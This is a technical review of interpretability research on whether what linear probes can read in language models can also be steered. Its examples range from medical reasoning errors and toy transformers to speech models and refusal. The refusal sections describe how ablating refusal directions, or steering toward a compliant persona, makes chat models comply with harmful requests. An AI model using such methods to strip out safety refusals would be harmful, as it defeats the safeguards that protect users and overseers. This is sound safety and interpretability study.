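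Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The researchers then steered with probe directions, mean differences and vectors they optimized directly to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer components, token positions and steering strengths.

None of the methods helped consistently. In the best results from steering attention heads, on 256 test puzzles, the mean difference corrected 5 wrong answers and made 4 right ones wrong, while an optimized vector corrected 5 and made 3 wrong. Steering all 22 available heads with probe directions corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. These numbers are too small to rank the methods. Steering did change how long the model's solutions were and how often it backtracked, so weak steering alone can't explain the failure. The model is tiny and solves only one kind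 of puzzle, so the result is only limited evidence about larger reasoning models.

### Layer, token and metric

The result of comparing two directions can depend on the layer. Bajwa and Poesio found that high-stakes awareness was easiest to detect at layer 20 of 32 but easiest to steer at layers 6 to 10. They used mean differences to choose both sets of layers, which may have favoured the mean difference over the logistic probes. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the best truthfulness probe in LLaMA still had an AUROC of 0.937 at layer 28, but the mean difference's steering effect there was about 2% of its value at layer 10, so any differences between steering vectors at layer 28 would mostly be noise.

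Token position probably explains part of the sycophancy result. The sycophantic and honest replies shared a template and usually differed only in the last word. Averaging over all tokens dilutes that difference, whereas the last-token mean difference and the attention-based probe concentrate on it. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token mean difference, even though it was their best detector of sycophancy. They therefore compared steering with the mean difference averaged over all tokens to steering with a probe that could weight some tokens more than others.

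Token position also affects detection scores. *AxBench* gives a text the score of its highest-scoring token. When Sadeghi and Becker applied that method to directions they had estimated at the last token, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. This drop is a reason to avoid estimating a direction at one position and scoring it at others, but it isn't evidence against *AxBench*, which estimates its directions from all tokens.

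A steered model can score well on a poor metric even when its output is unusable. In the study of conflicting instructions, one probe direction appeared to raise compliance with the system prompt to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore counted only usable responses. *AxBench* takes the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency, so a text that gets zero for any of them gets zero overall. Sadeghi and Becker fixed the KL divergence on neutral sentences, but this doesn't fully replace such checks, because two interventions that affect the next token of a Wikipedia sentence equally may damage a long answer by very different amounts.

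A convincing comparison would therefore test each direction at its own best layer and token position, and report its effect on generated text at several levels of side effects. None of these studies does all of that. For now, the mean difference is a sensible first choice for steering, but it needs testing as much as a probe direction does, since removing a single instruction from the prompt made it fail in Gemma.

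## Can information be readable but not steerable, or the reverse?

Yes, experiments have found both. In some cases, linear probes could read the information, but none of the tested interventions changed the network's behaviour as intended. In others, interventions worked at layers where researchers could barely read the relevant information. These cases are easy to overinterpret, because steering can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the network uses the information.

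### Errors that probes detect but steering does not correct

If a probe can detect that a model has reasoned its way to a wrong answer, pushing the activations in the opposite direction might correct it. Liu (2026) tested this on medical exam questions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 questions ten times, with written reasoning. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. These errors look like good targets for steering because the model can answer the question.

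A linear probe on the last token of the response distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%, so the signal is weak, though statistically very reliable. A second probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu tried 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength on a test set of 1,273 new questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. Vectors matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). The probe's confidence on a question was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.5 points. Twenty-nine failures are much stronger evidence than one, but they are not independent, because the tests share a model and a set of questions.

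Liu also ablated the mean-difference direction for overthinking, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points. It should have risen if the direction carried only a harmful tendency. On a subset of 300 questions, ablating the direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while ablating ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average and lowered it by 2.0 at worst. So the model's answers depend on this direction, even though pushing along it does not correct them.

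The readable signal was still useful. When a related probe for correctness was used to select 40% of the test questions to leave unanswered, accuracy on the remaining questions was 5.5 percentage points higher than on the full set.

### Readable information that the output does not depend on

The readable information seems to matter much less in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026). Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets. Every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so the next closing bracket after "([{}" has to be "]". A network might solve this task by tracking the depth, which is the number of open brackets, or the distance between brackets in the nesting structure.

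Probes on the output of the final block partly recovered depth and distance, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35. Ablating the depth direction did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing the two dimensions most closely aligned with distance did not reduce accuracy either, while removing two random dimensions lowered it by 20 percentage points on average. The network relied on attention instead. When Sharma and colleagues stopped each closing position from attending to the matching open bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random connection.

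In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count shapes and found information in it that was readable but did not affect its answer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a token for each. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the token of any patch that contained an object, with over 90% accuracy. But when the researchers used activation patching to copy these tokens from the run on an image with two objects into the run on an image with one, the answer no longer changed.

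This last result partly follows from the architecture. The classifier at the end of a standard vision transformer reads only the CLS token, so an object token in the last layer's output cannot affect the answer. The CLS token showed a similar mismatch earlier in the network. Probes could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers.

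### Does better decoding predict a larger effect?

If decodability were a good guide to which information a model uses, steering should work best at the layers where probes work best. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tested this in three speech recognition models that make more transcription errors for some groups of speakers than for others. The researchers pushed the activations of speakers in the higher-error group towards those of the lower-error group and counted the errors again.

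In the Whisper model, probing for the speaker's sex worked best at layer 9, and steering worked best at layer 23. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers was 0.004. In the HuBERT model, probing for age worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the correlation was 0.64. A probe may help narrow the search for a steering layer in some models, but not in general. The benefits of steering were small everywhere. In 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues reran after a wider search, steering never cut the group's word error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points.

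These experiments measure transcription errors, not whether the model treats a voice as male or female. If errors don't fall, that is evidence that the chosen direction is not the main cause of the gap between groups, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the speaker's sex.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked the corresponding question across models instead of layers. They trained three kinds of probe to reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences from the activations of 32 language models. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and counted how often each model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For all three kinds of probe, a model's probe score did not significantly predict its accuracy on the benchmark as a whole.

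With only 32 models, this test could have missed a moderate relationship. For one of the probes, the reported fit implies a correlation of about 0.28, below the roughly 0.35 needed for significance in a sample of this size. Agarwal and colleagues also checked, on some of the hardest sentence pairs, whether the probe had found the grammatical link that the pair depends on, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in 40–60% of cases, which again gives little evidence of a relationship.

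Two of the probes did predict accuracy on one type of grammar, the agreement of words like "herself" with their antecedents. But a control probe trained on word meanings rather than grammar also correlated strongly with one of the grammar tests, so Agarwal and colleagues treat the isolated success with caution. They did not intervene on any model, so their results do not show whether a particular model uses the structure a probe finds in it.

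### Effects where the information seems unreadable

The counting model also showed the reverse, with information that affected its answer but was hard to decode linearly. Suppose one image contains a square and a rectangle, and another contains only the square. In the middle layers, copying the square's token from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2. The square is the same in both images, so its token must carry something about the rest of the image, but linear probes could recover the count from such tokens only weakly.

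The effect was as imprecise as the probes. In one test, Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into the run on an image that contained only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3.

In the early layers, copying the rectangle's token into an empty patch also raised the count, and probes for the count did poorly there too. This is less surprising, because an early token can represent "there is an object here" without representing the total. A probe for the presence of an object might well succeed, since what a probe can read depends on the labels, as with the black and white pieces in Othello. Activation patching also replaces an entire activation instead of adding one fixed direction, so these results show that the token affects the count but not that adding a fixed direction would change it.

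Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, makes a broader case with function vectors, which steer a model towards performing a task. The vector for naming capitals, for example, is the mean difference between the model's activations on prompts with solved examples and on prompts without any. Nadaf tested 4,032 pairs across 12 tasks and 6 models to see whether a vector from one wording of a task works with another, and often it did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for capitals averaged 66.5% accuracy with the original wording and 63.2% with others.

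To test whether the answer was readable, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer:

$$\text{token scores at layer } \ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

These are the scores the model would give to each possible next token if it skipped all the layers after $\ell$. Nadaf counted a task as readable if, at some layer, the lens ranked the correct token among the top ten in more than 10% of cases. One task, reversing the sentiment of a phrase, needed a different measure. A task counted as steerable if the function vector produced the correct answer in more than 10% of cases.

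Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both readable and steerable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only readable and 1 was neither. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the best steering setting reached 88% while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. Nadaf writes that steering matched or beat the lens for every task on every model, but the paper's figures include exceptions. The base version of Mistral, for example, scored 100% with the lens and 92% with steering on translation into Spanish.

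The ten steerable-only cases are compatible with the decodability claim, because the logit lens is not a trained probe. It can detect the answer only if the activation encodes it the way the last layer would. If an activation stores the answer in its second coordinate and the unembedding uses only the first, a linear probe can recover the answer but the logit lens cannot.

Nadaf then trained a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer to decode the answers, and compared it with a control probe trained on shuffled answers. The nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, it placed the correct token in the top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the lens. A linear probe might have found some of these answers too.

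This probe was a poor test of the other five cases, which Nadaf describes as invisible to every decoder tried. Three concern the colours of objects. With only about eight colours to choose from, the real probe and the control both get high top-ten scores, so comparing them is uninformative. The probe also missed answers that the lens recovered. For capitals in the base Gemma model, the lens scored 93% and the probe 0%. One likely reason is that the test countries did not appear in the probe's training data, so their capitals were rarely among the answers it was trained on.

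The steering and lens scores also use different criteria. For most tasks, steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens score considers only the next token. This may explain why, in steered runs of Llama-3.1-8B on capitals, the lens found the answer in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token scores, so without this difference it should find the answer whenever steering succeeds.

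Nadaf's main comparison also applies the lens and the probe to runs without steering. A function vector can supply an instruction that the original prompt lacked, and the later layers can then compute the answer. The answer need not have been readable before the instruction was added.

### When reading and steering agree

Some concepts are both readable and steerable. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, collected activations for 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. The "language axis" is the component that best separates the two languages. In a small Qwen model, pushing English prompts along this axis at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. Pushing in the opposite direction cut the share of Chinese characters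 from 89% to 0.1%, while random vectors left it at 86.6%. In a small Llama model, random vectors in the late layers also changed the output language somewhat, which made the comparison less clear.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used mean differences to predict five models' yes-or-no answers on four tasks before the models had written any reasoning. For questions about anachronisms and about socially acceptable behaviour, the AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model. It was lowest, at 0.69 to 0.88, for logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally improved accuracy the most. The models may not yet have computed the answer to a logic problem when the reasoning begins.

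The researchers then added the same directions to the activations while the model wrote, at the layer where the probe had worked best. The abstract of a conference version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that this flipped over 50% of answers. If strong steering reduced the model to guessing, it would also flip half of its yes-or-no answers, so the result needs a control. Random perpendicular vectors of equal length approached 50% at high strengths, but the probe directions always flipped more answers, especially in the two largest models.

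Probing and steering may both work in some models but not in others. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model trained specifically to reason, the probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

### Why an intervention can fail

An intervention can fail for several reasons. The push may be too small, or applied at the wrong layer or token. Later layers may undo it or not use it. The network may hold other copies of the information, or the direction may be entangled with features that the task requires. These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can rule out some of them in particular cases.

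When steering fails, the easiest explanation to check is usually that the push was too weak. Liu's pushes were typically about 17% as long as the activations, and in three conditions that Liu examined closely, they changed 38–56% of the model's answers. They were clearly strong enough to affect the answers, but they did not make them more accurate. Steering with the vector from the most accurate probe raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points, and pushing harder turned this gain into a loss of 3.8 points. To rule out a fault in the code, Liu used the same program to steer whether the model refused 50 borderline requests. The model's behaviour changed in the intended direction on seven requests and in the opposite direction on none.

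Steering at the wrong layer is a harder explanation to rule out. Srivastav's vectors for switching from English to Chinese worked well at layers 17 to 23 but poorly at layer 12, so an experimenter who tried only layer 12 might have concluded that the axis has little effect. The layers that work may depend on the language pair, since switching from English to Spanish also succeeded at layers 5 to 7, where switching to Chinese did not. Liu varied the layer, steered up to five layers at once and took some vectors from the end of the prompt. A simple mistake about location is therefore less likely, though steering might still work at a layer or token Liu did not try.

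The null result in the bracket experiment is probably due in part to where the probes were placed. They read the final block's output, after attention has already retrieved the matching bracket. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe directions from the query and key vectors that determine attention. Removing eight dimensions there reduced attention on the matching bracket by 0.78, from about 0.98. They describe no random control for this test, and removing eight random dimensions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 49 points, so part of the drop in attention may be general damage. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

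The speech experiments can distinguish steering that later layers undo from steering that persists but brings little benefit. In Wav2Vec2, steering male voices raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.9%. By the last layer, the share was 41%, compared with 40% without steering, so the later layers had undone nearly all of the change. In Whisper, similar steering still gave 97% at the last layer of the encoder, compared with 5% without steering. Bourrel and colleagues can therefore rule out fading as the reason Whisper's word error rate fell by only 0.24 points, although the original gap between the sexes was itself only 0.76 points.

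Redundant copies of information mainly affect ablation. Sharma and colleagues trained four small transformers to match a verb to its subject. In three of them, blocking one connection from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth was much less affected because its first layer also carried information about the subject. Blocking the connection in both layers destroyed its accuracy too. Copies may also explain why patching the CLS token failed in the middle layers of the counting model, since attention in later layers could write the original count back into it from the object tokens.

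Sharma and colleagues argue that distance information in the bracket task is not spread over many dimensions, because removing a larger probe subspace did less damage than removing a random subspace of the same size. But removing 16 probe dimensions still lowered performance by 32 points on average, with large variation. Fitting a new probe after the removal would test more directly for other copies of the distance information.

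Liu favours entanglement as the explanation for the medical questions. About 88% of the squared length of the overthinking direction lies along a direction shared by all types of wrong answer, and pushing along that shared direction lowered performance by 12.1 points. The harm from ablation is consistent with entanglement but, as Liu acknowledges, it is also consistent with the overthinking direction itself being necessary for correct reasoning.

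Liu contrasts this overlap with the refusal direction, which does steer the model and is almost perpendicular to the shared direction. The comparison is weak, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would also be almost perpendicular to the shared direction. Better evidence comes from a small neural network that Liu trained to adjust each activation individually, which raised accuracy by a modest but statistically significant 2.8 points. The failure of the 29 fixed linear interventions therefore doesn't show that every intervention at that layer would fail.

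Even a well-controlled null result can mislead. In the bracket task, a linear probe identified the matching open bracket from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, and the network needs this information to close the bracket correctly. Yet ablating the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention connection, so an auditor who relied on this ablation could badly underestimate the information's importance.

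## What does a successful steering vector prove?

A successful steering vector proves that adding the vector is sufficient to change the model's behaviour in the intended way. It doesn't prove that the model needs the direction for this behaviour, that no other direction controls it, or that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs. Suppose a network refuses a request whenever $h_1 > 1$ or $h_2 > 1$, with harmless requests at $(0, 0)$ and harmful ones at $(0, 2)$. Adding $(2, 0)$ to a harmless request makes the network refuse it. But the network still refuses harmful requests when the first coordinate is ablated, adding $(0, 2)$ works just as well, and $h_1$ is 0 for every ordinary request.

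Refusal is the main test case in real models, because researchers have both added and ablated a refusal direction and then looked for others.

### One direction in 13 chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed mean differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests and selected the most effective difference vector. Adding this vector made the models refuse new harmless requests, and ablating its direction made them comply with many new harmful ones. They call the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

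Sufficiency is well supported, since the result held across five model families. Necessity seems to depend on context. After ablation, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of the harmful requests in one test when it had no system prompt, but only 4.4% when it had its default one.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. When Arditi and colleagues steered a Gemma model and asked for three health benefits of yoga, it declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. A direction meaning "this request is harmful" could produce that answer as easily as one meaning "refuse". They acknowledge that their directions may represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

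Ablation gives some evidence about whether a model normally uses a direction, because it removes a component that ordinary inputs produce. In one small model that the researchers examined more closely, this component was large for harmful requests and much smaller for harmless ones. Together, these results suggest that the model normally uses the direction when it refuses.

### Other directions also control refusal

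Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that a direction can be sufficient to cause refusal without being necessary for it. They computed 11 refusal directions for different kinds of request, such as help with crimes, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and benign requests. Yet ablating any one of them stopped at most 14.1% of its refusals of harmful requests, while ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81.1%. They also report that ablating the main safety direction suppressed safety refusals, so the low percentages may depend on the test requests.

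A shared component could explain this pattern. If 11 unit vectors all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.74 with their average. Adding any one of them therefore moves activations 74% as far along the average as adding a vector of the same length that points directly along it. But if an activation lies along the average, ablating one of the 11 directions leaves 45% of its length along the average. Adding a vector can therefore work when it only partly overlaps with the direction that matters, while ablation works only if the overlap is nearly complete.

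Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, optimized directions for their effect on refusal instead of computing mean differences. They found whole cones of refusal directions,

$$\left\{ \sum_i \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero} \right\},$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models.

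A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. If refusal depended on a single linear readout $r \cdot h$, adding any vector with a positive inner product with $r$ would promote refusal. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.45 with $r$, so all five would work through the same readout. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced by steering with the mean difference. They note that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

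They therefore tested whether perpendicular directions act independently, and found that they don't always. Ablating one direction reduced how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers. For example, suppose a layer adds $\max(0, h_1)$ to the second coordinate. It turns $(2, 1)$ into $(2, 3)$, but if we first ablate $h_1$, it outputs $(0, 1)$, so the second coordinate is 1 instead of 3 even though the two axes are perpendicular.

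*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a similar interaction. Steering toward a compliant persona suppressed refusal, even though the persona direction's cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Each persona direction has a small component opposite to the refusal direction, but the paper argues that this component cannot explain the effect.

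Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal. In a small Gemma model, ablating four or more of them together suppressed refusal more than ablating the mean-difference direction did. These results are better evidence for multiple mechanisms than the cones are.

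One direction can be enough to control a behaviour even when other directions also work. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models they tested and adding more helped little, but several distinct directions worked about equally well. When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, even five dimensions did not control refusal reliably. This failure is weaker evidence than the success, because it shows only that three extraction methods did not find a suitable subspace.

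Refusal training may partly determine how many refusal directions a model has. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that the main refusal axis resembles the changes that refusal training makes to activations. It also reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make ablation less effective.

### Can behaviour identify a unique vector?

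Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next-token scores with respect to the activation on prompt $x$. A small push $av$ changes the scores by approximately $a\,J(x)v$. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ is in the null space of $J(x)$, meaning that $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then

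$$a\,J(x)(v + \beta v_0) = a\,J(x)v \quad \text{for every number } \beta,$$

so infinitely many vectors have the same effect in this approximation.

The algebra is correct, but it covers only small pushes and requires a null space. The Jacobian has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Language models usually have many more tokens than coordinates, so the matrix's shape does not guarantee a null space. The paper's formal assumptions do not guarantee one either. The null space can also differ between prompts. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, and the scores depend only on $h_1$ for one prompt and only on $h_2$ for another. Each prompt then has a null space, but the only vector in both is zero.

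To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied across 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 directions with non-negligible variation in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But if they took one activation per prompt, as their definitions suggest, the activations could vary in at most 199 directions. At least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 90% of Qwen's 2,048 would then have shown no variation, regardless of what the network computed. Pushing activations along a direction in which they normally vary little can also have a large effect on the output, and the paper acknowledges that it does not verify that low variation means no effect.

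Their behavioural test compared steering with $v$ to steering with $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector, for five traits such as formality and politeness. The average Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. However, the added vectors had length 1, while $v$ kept its original length. If $v$ had length 10, adding one of these vectors changed the steering direction by less than 6 degrees.

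A second test used perpendicular vectors as long as $v$. These were clearly not in the null space, because they changed the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector to $v$ changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. But we should expect a ratio below 1 even without a null space. A random vector is almost perpendicular to $v$, so the difference between the two is about $\sqrt2$ times as long as either. If every direction affected the scores equally, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. Qwen's five ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, as we would expect if its steering vectors affect the scores more than random vectors do.

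Two sentiment vectors in Llama with a cosine of −0.54 also gave similar classifier scores ($d = 0.19$), which may be because neither changed sentiment much. One was a mean difference and the other a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary. In the linear approximation, reversing a vector reverses its effect, so if the principal component had changed sentiment strongly, the match would have depended on which sign was chosen.

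Some effects were not negligible either. For truthfulness and agreeableness, $d$ reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used to extract the vectors. The paper attributes this to higher variance in the classifier scores, but higher variance makes $d$ smaller for a given difference between averages.

Still, the broader conclusion that behaviour does not determine a unique vector is right. For a linear readout $r \cdot h$, any two vectors with the same inner product with $r$ have the same effect on the readout. Whether two vectors are equivalent also depends on how finely we measure behaviour. The 11 directions of Joad and colleagues produced similar refusal rates but different styles of refusal. Some refusals emphasized that the model is not human, while others cited illegality or harm.

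### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering may also put a model into states that it never reaches without it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. Intuitively, the possible prompts are countable, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous space, and a random shift has zero probability of landing on one of them.

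Steering vectors usually come from the model's own activations, so they are not random, and Mishra and colleagues have to treat them as functions of the weights $\Theta$ in their proof. For any two prompts, let $g(\Theta)$ be the squared distance between the steered activation on one and the ordinary activation on the other. If the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $g$ is not zero, so randomly drawn weights give $g = 0$ with probability zero. They use earlier work to extend the result to trained weights. They also prove that if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

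The theorem rules out only exact matches. Similarly, a random real number is almost surely irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The theorem would also apply to a push a billion times shorter, which would hardly change the model's behaviour. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close prompts can get to an exact match.

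Their experiments suggest that the gap can be large in practice. In three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, they searched token by token for prompts of the same length as the original that would reproduce the steered activations. They found none, and the nearest tokens usually reconstructed the original prompt. In a separate test, longer prompts led a Llama model to answer harmful requests without steering. The resulting activations were further from the steered ones than the original prompt's activations were, so the same behaviour can have different internal causes.

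Successful steering shows how the later layers respond to an altered activation. It doesn't show that ordinary inputs cause the behaviour in the same way, or that there is a prompt that could cause it. The theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt, since different activations can lead to the same output.

### Days of the week

Some features need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues cite circular representations of days and months, in which the model's computation depends on a two-dimensional structure and no single direction is enough. Suppose the activation for day $k$ is

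$$h_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Moving day $k$ forward by one means adding the displacement $h_{k+1} - h_k$. The seven displacements each have length 0.87, but they point in different directions and add up to zero, so the mean difference for "one day later" is the zero vector. The correct intervention is a rotation by about 51 degrees, which is a linear map but not the addition of a fixed vector.

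A fixed vector can still succeed at a narrower task. If Monday is at $(1, 0)$, adding a large multiple of $(1, 0)$ moves every activation towards Monday's direction. A researcher who tested only that would find a reliable "Monday direction" and could miss the circle. Testing for linear separability wouldn't reveal the circle either, because a line can separate any one day from the other six.

### Reliability across inputs and models

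*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that steering vectors have substantial limitations even on inputs like those used to compute them. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made steering much less effective. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors computed from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. The vectors often pointed in different directions, yet no prompt type clearly worked best.

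Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. For example, if half of the pairs differ by $(1, 3)$ and the other half by $(1, -3)$, the mean difference is $(1, 0)$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each pair's difference. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative activations were better separated, so separability may help predict whether steering will work.

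*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) cites Tan and colleagues and *Steering Off Course* (Da Silva et al., 2025) for the finding that steering effects vary substantially across prompts, concepts and models. Raj tested seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers for steering were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% through Qwen2.5.

The results also depended on the format of the test. Raj selected the vectors using questions with two possible answers and then had the models write free text, which another model rated from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, steering moved the average rating in the intended direction, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, the average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with either negative or positive steering.

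### Side effects and semantic specificity

Steering may impair other abilities even when it changes the target behaviour as intended. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction barely affected most benchmark scores but consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, for example from 61.8% to 59.5% in Llama-3 70B. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced this drop by 40% on average by using optimized directions, so some of it came from the choice of direction rather than the loss of refusal.

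Raj selected steering strengths that kept score losses on three benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested the same settings on new questions. With a limit of 3 percentage points, 40 of 55 interventions still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 did. The settings chosen for the 3-point limit lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark that Raj had not used to select them. That test had only 64 questions, and the decline was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

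A vector can also produce correct answers without improving the reasoning behind them. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to almost every question in a logic test. It accepted the inference from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice". Steering raised the model's accuracy from 0% to 100% on questions whose correct answer was "contradiction", but a vector that always produced that answer would have scored 100% too. When the researchers applied the same vector to valid inferences, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%.

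Yuan and Vlachos trace the problem to the examples used to compute the vector. If the model succeeds exactly when it gives a particular label, the mean difference between successes and failures will capture that label. Testing the vector on unrelated trivia questions would not reveal this, because their answers don't include the words "entailment" and "contradiction". A test for this has to use the same labels on questions that the model already answers well.

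Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure specificity with two quantities. Completeness, $C$, is how thoroughly an intervention changes the representation of the target property. Selectivity, $S$, is how little it changes other properties. They combine the two into a reliability score, the harmonic mean

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

An intervention with completeness $C = 0.9$ and selectivity $S = 0.3$ has a reliability of 0.45. One that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of zero. All the methods tested showed a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones. More complete and reliable interventions had a greater effect on the model's behaviour.

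Measuring these quantities usually requires more probes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), which applies the same framework to Llama-3-8B, computes selectivity from how much a separate probe's predictions about a non-target property change. A high score shows that those predictions stayed the same, but later layers may use information that the probe does not detect.

### Controls that turn a demonstration into evidence

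Random vectors of the same length are the usual control for sufficiency, but they may disturb the model less than the steering vector does, so Raj added two more controls. The first recomputed the steering vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples in some pairs, so the data stayed the same but the labels no longer matched the concept. The second scaled random vectors until they changed predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. Across 109 interventions, the steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three controls had effects near zero. As Raj notes, this shows that the effects are specific to the learned directions, but not that those directions are unique.

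To test whether a model normally uses a direction, we can exchange its natural values between two unsteered inputs. If $u$ is a unit vector and the inputs have activations $h$ and $h'$, we replace $h$ with

$$h + \big(u \cdot h' - u \cdot h\big)\,u .$$

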